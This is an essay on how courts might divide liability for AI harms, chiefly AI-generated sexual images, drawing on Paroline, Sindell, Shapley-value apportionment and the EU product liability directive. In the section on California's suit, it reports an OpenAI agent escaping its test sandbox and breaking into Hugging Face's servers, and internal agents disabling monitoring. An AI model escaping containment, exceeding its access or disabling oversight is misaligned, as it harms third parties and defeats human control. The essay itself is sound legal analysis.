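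But these lawsuits are about deception. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, said in his office's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* that the state was seeking justice for the millions of residents with X accounts whom the company had misled. Many of those residents have never appeared in a sexual image. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and for the companies to give up their gains, which is restitution in the private-law sense. Neither amount depends on what any victim lost, so there is no loss to divide by relative role.

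Minnesota has gone further and made it unlawful to offer the tool. Since August 1, 2026, the state can fine a company $500,000 each time someone unlawfully uses its service to undress a person in a picture or downloads the result. A company cannot defend itself by blaming the user, because the law exists to prevent companies from enabling the user's crime. Seven violations would cost $3.5 million, more than all the losses Amy claimed. xAI calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion.

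xAI has challenged the Minnesota law as a violation of free speech, arguing that it could cover satire and harmless pictures of people in swimwear. According to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*, a federal judge has twice refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The second time, in September, he found that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The free speech question remains open.

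In most of these cases xAI could also try to rely on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. That protection does not cover content the service helped to create, and Grok generates the picture. A California judge recently considered a weaker version of this argument in a case about fraudulent investment advertisements on Meta's platforms. Atkins (2026) reports in *AI Tools May 'Disrobe' Meta Of Section 230 Shield, Judge Says* that the judge found a genuine factual dispute over whether Meta's AI tools had materially contributed to the advertisements. If Meta can lose its immunity by helping with an advertisement, xAI will have trouble claiming immunity for a picture its own model produced. Section 230 also offers no defence to a federal prosecution, and it mentions chapter 110 specifically.

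### When no user asked for the harm

California's lawsuit against OpenAI involves no criminal user. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the safety or rights of the community. He wants a judge to order the company to change those practices and give up any profits from them.

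Because no criminal intervened, the main question is whether OpenAI should have expected its own system to do this. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security. OpenAI can respond that nobody knew about the software flaw. But courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened, and developers isolate agents during tests because the agents might do damage outside.

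OpenAI responded that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. This may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it also suggests that the company could foresee the harm. Showing that competitors were no more careful is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although few other tugs carried them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

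Some of Bonta's evidence is less useful because it came after the July attack. He cites OpenAI's October report that its internal agents had been able to disable monitoring, and its November research on how supervision becomes harder as models improve. Both are better evidence of future danger than of what OpenAI could have foreseen in July.

California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for its own losses under California law, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted alone. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that somebody else was at fault, so xAI could still blame a user.

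The same principle would help the woman shown in sexual pictures that a company's 1,000 advertising agents made without being asked to. The company could not defend itself by blaming its agents, though she would still have to show that it had been careless in using them. If the company had bought access to another firm's model, the two firms could each try to blame the other.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

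Fault also depends on what a developer can still do after releasing a model. The Passau researchers concluded that safeguards must be state of the art when the user gains access to the model, which means at every request for a hosted model and at the time of download for downloadable weights.

This is a demanding rule for anyone who publishes weights. A researcher who uploaded a model in 2023 with the best safeguards of the time could be judged by 2026 standards if someone downloads it that year. The safe course would be to keep updating the model or take it down, but some academic archives are designed to prevent changes and deletions.

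xAI, which hosts Grok itself, reported suspending 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sending 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which it said had led to at least 244 arrests. These figures are evidence of care, but they also show that xAI knew people were regularly misusing Grok. If the same method of evading a filter appears in hundreds of reports and the company does nothing, a claim of negligence becomes much easier to prove.

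The Passau researchers advise developers to host a model rather than publish its weights and remain ignorant of how it is used. They reason that a host can improve its safeguards or shut the service down, and that experts will struggle to convince a court that they never considered the possibility of abuse. American negligence law should not reward deliberate ignorance either. A court can ask whether the decision to give up control of a model was reasonable given what the developer knew at the time. Reasonable care might include removing abuse images from the training data and testing how easily further training defeats the safeguards.

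If the developer took such precautions, the case against whoever later adapted the model is much stronger. Someone who fine-tunes a general model on pictures of one woman and labels the file with her name has chosen the victim. That person is usually harder to find than the developer and has less money, which may tempt courts to find the developer at fault so that the victim is compensated. But under negligence law, a developer is not careless just because the person who adapted its model can't be found.

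### The case against wider liability

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability for misuse would leave out the benefits a model brings to people other than its developer. Suppose a model is worth $10 million a year to everyone, including $2 million in profit to the developer, and misuse causes $3 million of harm a year that no reasonable precaution would prevent. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $1 million a year and probably withdraw the model, although the benefits exceed the harm by $7 million. Under negligence, it would not have to pay and could keep offering the model. The victims would then bear the $3 million, which is a serious drawback of the rule he prefers.

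He also thinks the prospect of liability, even for negligence, can discourage developers from looking for dangers and disclosing them. A company that studies how its model might cause harm creates evidence that the harm was foreseeable, so it would have less to hand over in a lawsuit if it avoided the question. Because governments and the public rely heavily on developers to discover these risks, he considers liability after the fact inadequate by itself and in some respects perverse. He wants regulation in advance, with officials or independent experts checking that developers investigate properly.

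Recent lawsuits support this concern. Virginia quotes instructions to Grok that xAI had published, and California quotes OpenAI's published research. The German suggestion that a ban on abuse images could count against the developer creates the same incentive for secrecy on a smaller scale. But secrecy has legal risks too, since California also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency. A court could reduce the problem by treating a failure to investigate obvious dangers as negligence in itself, though it would still have to decide which dangers were obvious.

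The argument about benefits is also much weaker for some systems than for others. A general image model has many legitimate uses, whereas an app that exists to undress people in photographs has almost none, so society loses very little if it goes out of business. The tort scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey have argued for different liability rules for different kinds of AI system. For sexual images, this could mean strict liability for nudifier apps and negligence for general models. Somebody would have to decide which rule applies to Grok, a general chatbot with an advertised "spicy mode".

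If liability requires fault, a court applying the *Paroline* model could calculate a developer's causal role to the nearest percentage point and still have no reason to make it pay. Suppose that three developers' models were used to make the 10,000 images of the woman. Developer A's models made 6,000, and A had no filters and advertised nudity. Developer B's made 3,000, because some users managed to evade its strong filters. Developer C's made 1,000, after C carefully published its weights and a stranger fine-tuned them on her photographs. She would have a good claim against A, a poor one against B, and a better claim against the stranger than against C. Up to 4,000 of the images would then come from models whose developers had done nothing wrong. This cannot happen with people who knowingly possess abuse images, because possession is itself the crime.

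## Measuring a developer's share

A court that finds developer A at fault must still decide how much of the woman's $1,000,000 A owes. Under *Paroline*, A would owe an amount matching its relative role, so the court would have to compare a company that trained a model with a stranger who typed a request into it. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote its list of factors for people who had all done much the same thing, and several of those factors don't work when the contributors did different things.

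### The *Paroline* factors applied to developers

| Factor in *Paroline* | Counterpart for an AI developer | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| How many images of the victim he possessed | How many images of her its models made | Yes, if someone can trace them |
| Whether he reproduced or distributed images | Whether it published weights or ran a public service | Only in part |
| Any connection to the original production | Whether its model made the images | No, because this is true of every developer in the case |
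| Number of past defendants | Developers and users whom courts have already held liable | Not yet, because there are hardly any |
| Number of future offenders likely to be convicted | Developers and users whom courts are likely to hold liable | For developers, but not for most users |
| Number of all offenders | Everyone who had a part in any image of her | No, because the parts are too unequal |
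| Other facts about his causal role | Safeguards, advertising, warnings | Mostly evidence of fault |

The number of images is the most useful factor, since it separates A's 6,000 from C's 1,000.

Distribution is harder to apply to developers. Someone who shares a file passes on the picture that hurts the victim, whereas a developer that publishes its model's weights passes on a tool. A million people could download it without any of them making a picture of the victim, so the number of downloads is a poor measure of her loss. A public chatbot is also a tool, but when Grok posted altered pictures as replies on X, it distributed them in the ordinary sense.

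The three factors that count people fail for a different reason, which is that users and developers contribute unequally to the harm. Dividing Amy's losses by a number of possessors made some sense because one possessor was much like another. If a judge divided the woman's loss equally among the 4,000 users and three developers, A would owe about $250, the same as a user who made one picture. If the judge counted only the developers, each would owe a third, although A's models made six times as many images as C's.

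A judge could also mistakenly count safeguards twice. If B's filters blocked half of the abusive requests, B's total of 3,000 images already reflects that, so lowering B's share again because of the filters would double-count them. Safeguards matter a great deal in deciding whether B was careless, which is a separate question from how much harm B caused.

### Causal role, fault and market share

Three measures are easy to confuse. Causal role is how much a party contributed to the harm, fault is how badly it behaved, and market share is how much of the relevant business it had. They can give very different results for the same three companies. The last row of this table is invented.

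| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of the woman | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Fault, if B and C took reasonable care | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of all image generation | 20% | 50% | 30% |

*Paroline* uses the first measure. Colorado chose the second in a 2026 law on automated decisions. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law divides responsibility between developers and deployers by relative fault in certain discrimination cases.

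The third comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that companies sold to prevent miscarriages. About 200 companies had made DES from an identical formula, and so many years had passed that nobody could tell whose pills her mother had taken.

The court already had a rule for victims who could not identify the wrongdoer. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man and a shot hit him in the eye. The court held both liable for the whole injury unless one could prove that the shot was not his. But Sindell's appeal involved only five of the 200 companies, and the one that had made the pills might not be among them. The court therefore devised a new rule. If Sindell sued companies that together had a substantial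 share of the DES market, each would owe a percentage of her losses equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after she was born.

Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company with a small share would have to pay even though it had probably done nothing to Sindell. That is true of any single case, but the errors tend to cancel out over many cases. Suppose a company sold 10 percent of all DES and 1,000 women each lost $100,000. It would pay each of them $10,000, or $10 million in total. That is also what it would owe if courts could identify the 100 women its pills had injured and make it pay them in full.

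Other courts have been divided. Geistfeld, in *The Doctrinal Unity of Alternative Liability and Market-Share Liability*, cites a 2005 count in which no more than 20 jurisdictions had decided whether to adopt the rule and nine had rejected it. New York went further than California by making a company owe its share even if the plaintiff clearly could not have taken its drug, as Page (2019) explains in *Write This Down*.

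Dividing liability by market share depends on every pill being equally dangerous, but some image models are more dangerous than others. Suppose developers A and B each receive half of all abusive requests, and A's model complies with 60 percent of them while B's complies with 1 percent. A's model then makes about 98 percent of the resulting images, but a market-share rule would charge the two developers equally, so B would pay for harm caused by A's lack of filters.

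Geistfeld thinks the reasoning behind *Sindell* can extend beyond identical products if courts look at the risk each defendant created. For AI, an expert could test how often each model complies with abusive requests and multiply that rate by the number of requests it receives. This would be much fairer to B. But it would estimate what the models usually do, and a court does not need an estimate if the images can be traced.

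*Sindell* fits some deployers much better. If 30 "nudifier" sites run the same downloaded model with the same settings, their products are interchangeable, and a woman may not be able to find out which site made her picture. Page gives the similar example of several firms that sell products 3D-printed from identical blueprints.

The market-share rule also addresses a different problem from *Paroline*. Only one company made the pills that Sindell's mother took on any given day, so a defendant's market share is roughly the chance that it made them. Everyone who possessed Amy's images was supposedly part of the cause, so her lawyers' "market share" of one part in 71,000 was a portion of the harm. The teenagers in Tennessee are in a position like Sindell's because they do not know whether xAI's or Stability AI's model altered their photographs, but *Summers* is the closer precedent because only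 two companies are suspected.

### Dividing one image between a user and a model

Counting images does not show how to divide the loss from one image between its user and its developer, and philosophical measures of responsibility may not help either. *Responsibility and blame* defines someone whose act was necessary for an outcome as responsible to degree 1. The user and the developer would both be responsible to degree 1, which may be a fair description but does not show how much of the loss each should pay.

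The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, always adds up to exactly 100 percent. It is a contributor's average added effect over all the orders in which the contributors could join. To calculate it, one needs to know *v(S)*, the harm that each possible group *S* would cause without the others. A contributor's added effect in one order is

*v*(everyone who joined earlier, plus the contributor) − *v*(everyone who joined earlier).

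Take one user and one model, both necessary for an image that causes $100 of loss. There are two possible orders:

- If the user joins first, nothing happens until the model joins, so the model adds $100.
- If the model joins first, nothing happens until the user joins, so the user adds $100.

Each adds $100 in one order and nothing in the other. The average is $50, or half.

Suppose the user needs only one of two interchangeable models, M1 and M2. The user and the two models can be added in six orders, and in each order the full $100 goes to whichever one completes a working pair.

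| Order of joining | Who adds the $100 |
|---|---|
| User, M1, M2 | M1 |
| User, M2, M1 | M2 |
| M1, user, M2 | User |
| M2, user, M1 | User |
| M1, M2, user | User |
| M2, M1, user | User |

The user's share is four sixths, or 2/3, and each model's is 1/6.

This second answer is mathematically correct but would be a bad rule for liability, because it would make a developer pay for an image its model did not produce. If the user made the image with M1, M2 was not used at all, yet the calculation gives it a sixth because it could have produced the image.

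The existence of M2 also reduces what M1's developer owes, from $50 to less than $17. With ten interchangeable models, the user's share would be 10/11 and each model's 1/110, so the developer whose model made the picture would owe 91 cents. Each careless developer would reduce what the others owe. A court should therefore include in the calculation only those who took part in what actually happened. This excludes M2 and returns M1's share to half.

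The Shapley value has advantages once the court has made that choice. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, point out that a person can be unnecessary for a harm and still contribute to it. In the example of the three people leaning on a car, none is a but-for cause, but each has a Shapley value of one third.

But the shares can change abruptly when the facts change slightly. If the three push with 50 units of force each and a fourth person adds one unit with a finger, the finger's share depends on how much force the car needs to move. If it needs 100 units, the finger never makes the difference, so its share is zero. If it needs 101, no two of the strong pushers can move it alone, but any three of the four people can, so the finger's share is a quarter, the same as everyone else's. No court could defend a rule that makes a trivial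 contributor an equal one because the car needs one more unit of force, particularly when nobody has measured how much it needs.

The method works best when there is good evidence of how much harm each cause would have done alone, as with asbestos and smoking. *Causality and Association* (2007) gives approximate figures for lung cancer: asbestos alone multiplies the risk by 6, smoking alone by 11, and both together by 51. Of every 51 cancers among smokers exposed to asbestos, 1 would have occurred without either, asbestos alone accounts for 5, smoking alone for 10, and the other 35 required both. (The paper attributes 50 of every 65 cases to the combination, which is inconsistent with its own figures.) The Shapley value divides the 35 equally, so asbestos is responsible for 22.5 of the 50 extra cancers and smoking for 27.5.

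With an AI-generated image, neither the request nor the model has an independent effect to measure, because neither produces a picture alone. The whole loss therefore requires both, like the 35 cancers. The half-and-half split comes entirely from the method's rule that contributors in identical positions receive identical shares.

### The shares in the running example

If the $1,000,000 is divided equally among the 10,000 images, each image accounts for $100. If the user and the developer each owe half of that, A owes $300,000, B owes $150,000 and C owes $50,000. The average user, who made two and a half images, owes $125. These figures assume that everyone is liable, but a court that requires fault might order only A and the users to pay.

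Other ways of splitting each image produce very different amounts:

| Split of each $100 | A | B | C | Average user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User and developer, half each | $300,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 | $125 |
| User, developer and a separate deployer, one third each | $200,000 | $100,000 | $33,333 | $83 |
| User 90%, developer 10% | $60,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $225 |

The second row shows a weakness in the method. If A runs its own chatbot, it counts as one contributor and owes half. If A moves the chatbot to a subsidiary, the two companies count as separate contributors and together owe two thirds. The user's debt falls by a third, although he has done the same thing. A court would have to treat companies under common control as one, as it presumably would with xAI and X, but the problem would remain when the developer and deployer are independent.

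The third row accounts for fault. According to the third Restatement, American tort law divides damages by causation as far as possible, then divides the rest by responsibility. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, show that a weighted version of the Shapley value matches this two-step process. Someone chooses a weight for each contributor, and the contributors split any harm that would not have happened without all of them in proportion to those weights. If a judge thinks a user who deliberately targeted a woman deserves nine times the weight of a careless developer, the user owes $90 of each $100 of that harm.

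For an image that needed both parties, then, the formula returns the weights the judge chose. It can make a judge's reasoning explicit and consistent from one case to the next, which would address part of Chief Justice Roberts's complaint about arbitrary awards. But the judge can't use it to decide whether the right weights are one to one or nine to one, and A owes five times as much under the first as under the second.

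In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) offer some guidance on the weights. They imagine 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so each has almost no individual blame. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assess the group by how much its members could have reduced the risk by coordinating and how burdensome that would have been, then divide the group's blame using the Shapley value. On this approach, three developers who could have agreed on common filters look considerably more blameworthy than they do separately. Four thousand anonymous users could hardly have coordinated, but that is a poor excuse, since each intended to make a sexual picture of the woman. The definition doesn't consider malice, so a court would have to account for it separately.

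The assumption that each image accounts for $100 is also doubtful, because it conflicts with the view that a victim's distress rises quickly at first and then levels off. Suppose her loss grows steadily up to 3,500 images and then stops growing. A's images alone would cause all of the loss, B's alone 86 percent and C's alone 29 percent, while any two developers' images together would cause all of it. If the developers still bear half of the loss between them, the Shapley value assigns about $238,000 to A, $202,000 to B and $60,000 to C. B would owe nearly as much as A for half as many images, because images beyond the first 3,500 add nothing to the loss.

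The 3,500 figure is invented. Giving each image equal value is at least simple, and a court can do it without pretending to know how anyone's distress varies. It also makes the calculation manageable. With 4,003 contributors, the number of possible orders has more than 12,000 digits, but if each image counts separately, a court needs to consider only one user and one model at a time. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) has a similar shortcut for harm that spreads through a chain of parties.

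*Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds that both the NESS test and the Shapley value give wrongdoers the right incentives to take care, essentially because the victim receives full compensation. Full compensation here would require the 4,000 users to pay their $500,000.

### What technical evidence can supply

All these calculations depend on the image counts of 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000, which someone has to establish. The best source is a hosted service's logs. A log can link a request to an account, a time and a finished picture, and an investigator can compare the stored picture with a file the police have found. But if the request came through another company's app, the log may identify only the app. A company may also have deleted the records. A developer has no logs when people run its model's weights on their own computers, so C's 1,000 images would be much harder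 to prove than A's 6,000. A court that counted only traceable images would favour developers who keep no records.

Provenance marks can fill some of the gaps. Some developers attach signed information about a picture's origin to the file, and others alter the pixels in a pattern that only software can detect. A screenshot removes the attached information. The hidden pattern is more durable, though someone running downloaded weights can often turn off the step that adds it. A mark from B's model is therefore good evidence that the model made the picture, but a missing mark is poor evidence that it did not. Even a perfect mark identifies only the model, so a court would still need to find the user and anyone who had fine-tuned the model.

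Logs and marks show which model took part. Attribution methods try to estimate how much each ingredient contributed, and most concern training data. Retraining a model without a particular photograph would show what difference the photograph made, but repeating this for millions of photographs would take far too much computing. Some methods therefore estimate the effect mathematically, and others measure how closely a finished picture resembles each training picture. Resemblance is particularly risky as evidence because two pictures can look alike without one having influenced the other.

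Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, tried to divide the credit for one image among the training pictures, the base model, the fine-tuning work and the user's prompt. They wanted to share revenue, but dividing liability would raise the same problem. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with small fine-tuned add-ons, including one for a claymation style and one for a particular man's face. They used software to score how closely the output from different combinations of components resembled the final image, then calculated Shapley values from the scores. They also gave less weight to components from earlier stages.

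They then compared the results with the opinions of 100 volunteers. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the ordinary Shapley value scored 0.72 and their modified version scored 0.84. One test image had almost no claymation, and 98 percent of the volunteers thought the claymation add-on had hardly any influence. The ordinary Shapley value gave the add-on 5 percent of the credit at that stage, because the software finds some resemblance between almost any two pictures. An older method gave it 13 percent. The modified version gave it 1.2 percent, close to the volunteers' 1 percent.

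The improvement is less impressive than it looks because Shi and colleagues had already adjusted their method to fit human judgments. They acknowledge that attribution has no objective "gold standard", so agreement with volunteers is the best available test, but it does not test causation. People can see whether a picture looks like claymation, but not which photograph a model learned anatomy from. The experiment also involved a few known ingredients with ten training pictures per style, whereas a victim's lawyer would face an unknown chain and perhaps billions of pictures. An expert could use such a method to show that an add-on trained on the woman's face mattered much more than the general base model, but it would be rash to let the expert testify that the base model's share was 23 percent.

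The companies hold some of the missing evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, especially since full information about companies' risk management is not public. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests borrowing from Superfund, the American law on cleaning up polluted sites, by making each company in the chain liable for its share unless it can prove that it owes less. The proposal would also reduce a developer's liability when someone downstream has removed the safeguards. The burden of proof would suit A, which could use its logs to show that its models made 4,000 images and not 6,000. It would be harsh on C, which can't produce records of what strangers did with its weights, unless the court accepted other evidence, such as proof that the fine-tuner had removed C's safeguards.

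### How jurors divide the blame

In a criminal restitution case a judge sets the defendant's share, but in an American negligence case it is often jurors who assign percentages of fault. They may want to blame the AI itself, which cannot owe anyone money. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that blame with 199 Americans they recruited online. Each participant considered two of four scenarios: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of business data. The experiment had three phases:

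1. Participants divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI system.
2. They learned that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned some of the legal rules that turn fault into money, then divided it once more while a calculator showed who would pay what.

About 36 percent of participants blamed the AI in at least one scenario. They blamed it more often when the deployer had helped cause the harm, as in the leaked manuscript and data-loss scenarios.

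When participants could no longer blame the AI, they often moved some of its share to someone other than the deployer. Of the 97 responses in Nguyen and colleagues' study that had blamed the AI, 71 (73 percent) moved some of that blame to the victim, the user or both. This figure depends on the debatable assumption that the deployer should take on all of the AI's fault, so a participant who increased the other three shares in proportion counts as having moved blame away from the deployer. After allowing for this, the researchers still found a shift in 27 percent of responses, which is the more convincing result.

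One participant originally assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 percent to the deployer, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25 percent and the user's to 45 percent, while the deployer's fell to 30 percent. In many states a victim's own fault reduces her compensation, so on a $1,000,000 loss her larger share would cost her $150,000.

The third phase was more reassuring. Nguyen and colleagues had expected people to adjust their percentages after seeing the financial consequences, for example by raising the deployer's fault just enough to make it pay for everything. Only ten of 258 responses crossed such a threshold after participants learned of the relevant rule, compared with three of 131 in a comparison group. Several participants who crossed one gave a new factual reason for their decision without mentioning the money.

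None of the four scenarios involved sexual images or a user who meant to cause harm, and in each one the victim had done something a juror could criticise. Jurors would probably blame the woman in the running example much less, although a defence lawyer might point out that she had posted her photograph in public. The experiment also included no developer separate from the deployer. Nguyen and colleagues reason that the two can settle their shares by contract, which is plausible when one company buys access to another's model. C has no negotiated contract with the stranger who downloaded its weights, so a jury would have to divide the fault between them, and the experiment does not show how it would do so.

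## Who bears the part that no one pays

The fifth premise of the *Paroline* argument is that payments according to role add up to real compensation. Whether they do depends less on how a court measures the shares than on how many of the people who owe them ever pay. Even if a court carefully divides the woman's $1,000,000, she may collect only half of it.

Suppose that the police identify 100 of the 4,000 users, or 2.5 percent, and that all 100 can pay. Even that is probably optimistic, since many will have used false names or run a downloaded model at home.

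### What she receives under each rule

If the user and the developer each owe half of the loss from an image, the three developers together pay $500,000. The average user owes $125, so the 100 users add $12,500. The woman receives $512,500. The other 3,900 users owe the remaining $487,500, which nobody can collect. In pollution cases, lawyers use the term "orphan share" for the part of a clean-up bill owed by bankrupt or untraceable polluters.

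She receives less if B and C took reasonable care and only A was at fault. A pays $300,000 and the users still pay $12,500, for a total of $312,500. A court could order the users of B's and C's models to cover the halves that those developers do not owe, but so few users pay that this would add only about $5,000.

A minimum payment would help her a good deal. If each of the 100 users had to pay $3,000, the minimum Congress set for traffickers in 2018, they would contribute $300,000 in total. She would receive $800,000 if all three developers were liable, or $600,000 if only A were. Each user would pay 24 times his average share, and nearly all of the excess would go towards the debts of users nobody has found.

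Under joint and several liability she receives the full $1,000,000 as long as one liable developer can pay. She would presumably collect from A, which could then seek contribution of $150,000 from B, $50,000 from C and $12,500 from the users. A would still bear $787,500, because that includes the whole orphan share.

Keren-Paz and Wright mention an intermediate rule, used in one version of American law, that reassigns an insolvent defendant's share to everyone else in proportion to their responsibility, including the victim if she was partly at fault. If a court treated missing users the same way, everyone who pays would owe a little less than twice his original share. The table compares the results, rounded where necessary.

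| Rule | She receives, all three developers liable | She receives, only A liable | A's final cost, all three liable | Each paying user's cost, all three liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | $512,500 | $312,500 | $300,000 | $125 |
| Shares with a $3,000 minimum for users | $800,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 | $3,000 |
| Shares, with unpaid parts spread among those who pay | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $585,000 | $244 |
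| Joint and several liability, collected from A | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $787,500 | $125 |

American states differ on which of these rules applies. Nguyen and colleagues describe a common compromise in which a defendant can owe the whole loss only if it bears more than half of the fault. Developer A could easily fall short of that threshold. If a jury followed the even split between users and developers, A would be responsible for 30 percent of the woman's loss, although its models made 60 percent of the images.

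### Should one company pay for everyone?

Joint and several liability is best for the victim but can be very hard on a minor defendant. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 injury for which the victim and a rich defendant are each 1 percent at fault and a poor defendant is 98 percent at fault. The victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant. Developer C could end up in the rich defendant's position. If C were liable and A and B had gone bankrupt, C would owe $1,000,000, 20 times its share, for a tenth of the images.

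Keren-Paz and Wright give three reasons for not making each viewer of abuse images pay for the victim's entire loss. They were not writing about AI, and their reasons apply unevenly to AI developers.

They object first that full liability treats a viewer like the person who produced the images. This objection would spare the users in the example, and perhaps C, from full liability, but not A. They would keep full liability for anyone who played a major causal part, and a company whose models made 6,000 of 10,000 images surely did.

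They also object that a viewer who pays restitution has little chance of recovering any of it from other viewers. Developers A, B and C can find one another and probably have assets, so a right of contribution would work fairly well among them. Against anonymous users, it would work no better than it would have for Paroline.

The third objection is that one defendant may have harmed many people, and the first victims to sue can take everything he has. This is more serious for AI than it was for possessors because a popular model can be used to harm thousands of people. Suppose the operator of a "nudifier" app has $500,000, and 100 women have each lost $50,000. Under full liability, the first ten to win judgments could collect the full $500,000. If each woman could claim only a tenth of her loss from the operator, each of the 100 would receive $5,000. A share rule can therefore be fairer among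 victims even when it reduces what any one of them can claim.

The rules also create different incentives. Suppose a $400,000 filter would have prevented all of A's images, which account for $600,000 of the woman's loss. Omitting it was careless because it cost less than the harm it would have prevented. But under the share rule A owes only $300,000, so it would save money by omitting the filter and paying her. Under joint and several liability A would end up paying $787,500, so buying the filter would be cheaper.

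That figure is too high in a different way, since it exceeds the harm from A's own images. If A were liable without fault, it might spend $700,000 on a filter to prevent $600,000 of harm. Under negligence, it could skip the filter without being careless and owe nothing. Joint and several liability is therefore safer when only careless companies have to pay.

A $125 bill hardly deters users, and a $3,000 bill deters them more, but the prospect of prison probably matters more than either.

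### Sums that are not shares

Keren-Paz and Wright would give up measuring shares of this kind. Under their "equitable allocation" rule, a viewer would pay at least enough to compensate for the distress his offence would have caused alone or, preferably, together with a few similar offences. The victim could not recover more than her full loss, but every convicted offender would still have to pay, and any excess would go into a fund for other victims.

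The two disagree about how to set the amount. Wright wants judges to assess each defendant individually, while Keren-Paz prefers a flat sum because he thinks differences between viewers have no principled bearing on what each owes. They cite *Rees v. Darlington Memorial Hospital*, in which Britain's House of Lords awarded a mother £15,000 for the loss of autonomy involved in having an unplanned child, without trying to calculate what that loss was worth.

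Even a small percentage from each user can cover the whole loss if there are enough users. A Senate version of the 2018 Act would have limited a trafficker's payment to 1 percent of the victim's losses, which is $10,000 in the example. At that limit, the 100 users alone would cover the whole $1,000,000. Keren-Paz has suggested about 4 percent for clients of sex-trafficking victims, and at that rate 25 users would be enough. But many users could not pay $40,000, or even $10,000.

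The rule gives odd results for developers. If the loss again stops growing at 3,500 images, A would owe the full $1,000,000, B about $857,000 and C about $286,000. Together they would owe more than twice the woman's loss, and the surplus would go to the fund. C would pay nearly six times its share, even though the rule is designed to protect minor contributors from crushing liability.

The surplus is also hard to defend as compensation, because A would be paying people whom its models may never have harmed. Keren-Paz and Wright rely on limiting restitution to the victim's actual losses to keep it constitutional, and a payment into a fund for strangers does not obviously fit within that limit.

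Federal law already lets a victim who sues under section 2255 of title 18 choose a flat sum of $150,000. The 2018 amendment that set this sum also lets courts add punitive damages.

In *Doe v. Boland*, the case of the two girls whose stock photographs were altered, the families did not need a conviction. Dean Boland had avoided prosecution by signing an agreement in which he admitted what he had done. A fixed sum suits a case like this, with one known wrongdoer and a real injury that is hard to value.

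Section 2255 works much less well when there are thousands of wrongdoers, because it has no cap like the one in section 2259. If the woman in the example had been a child in the pictures and could collect $150,000 from each user, payments from seven users would more than cover her whole loss, and 100 users would owe her $15 million. Section 2255 would also do little against most developers, because it applies only to defendants who committed one of the listed crimes, which generally require knowledge or intent.

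### Joint liability in Europe

The European Union has chosen joint and several liability for defective products, including AI systems. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers only products that companies first put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026, so the Grok images of last winter fall outside it. Member states have to write the rules into their own law. Germany's parliament did so in October, according to the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by December 4 (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

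A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but she does not have to prove carelessness. She can collect full compensation from any liable company, which can then pursue the others under national law. Member states may not cap what she can recover from a company.

The directive also forbids courts from reducing a company's liability because a third party helped cause the damage. The standard example is a hacker who exploits a security flaw. If A's model is defective, A could not reduce its liability by arguing that a user committed a crime with it. This is close to the opposite of *Paroline*, where the majority insisted that a defendant should not pay for other people's conduct.

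The woman would also find her claim easier to prove. A company must disclose relevant records once her claim is plausible, and if it refuses, the court presumes a defect. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her damage, is likely.

But the directive may not cover sexual images. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) excludes information, including the content of media files, from the definition of a product. A could argue that the pictures, not the software, hurt the woman. She would answer that the software is defective because it readily makes such pictures, and hers seems the better argument.

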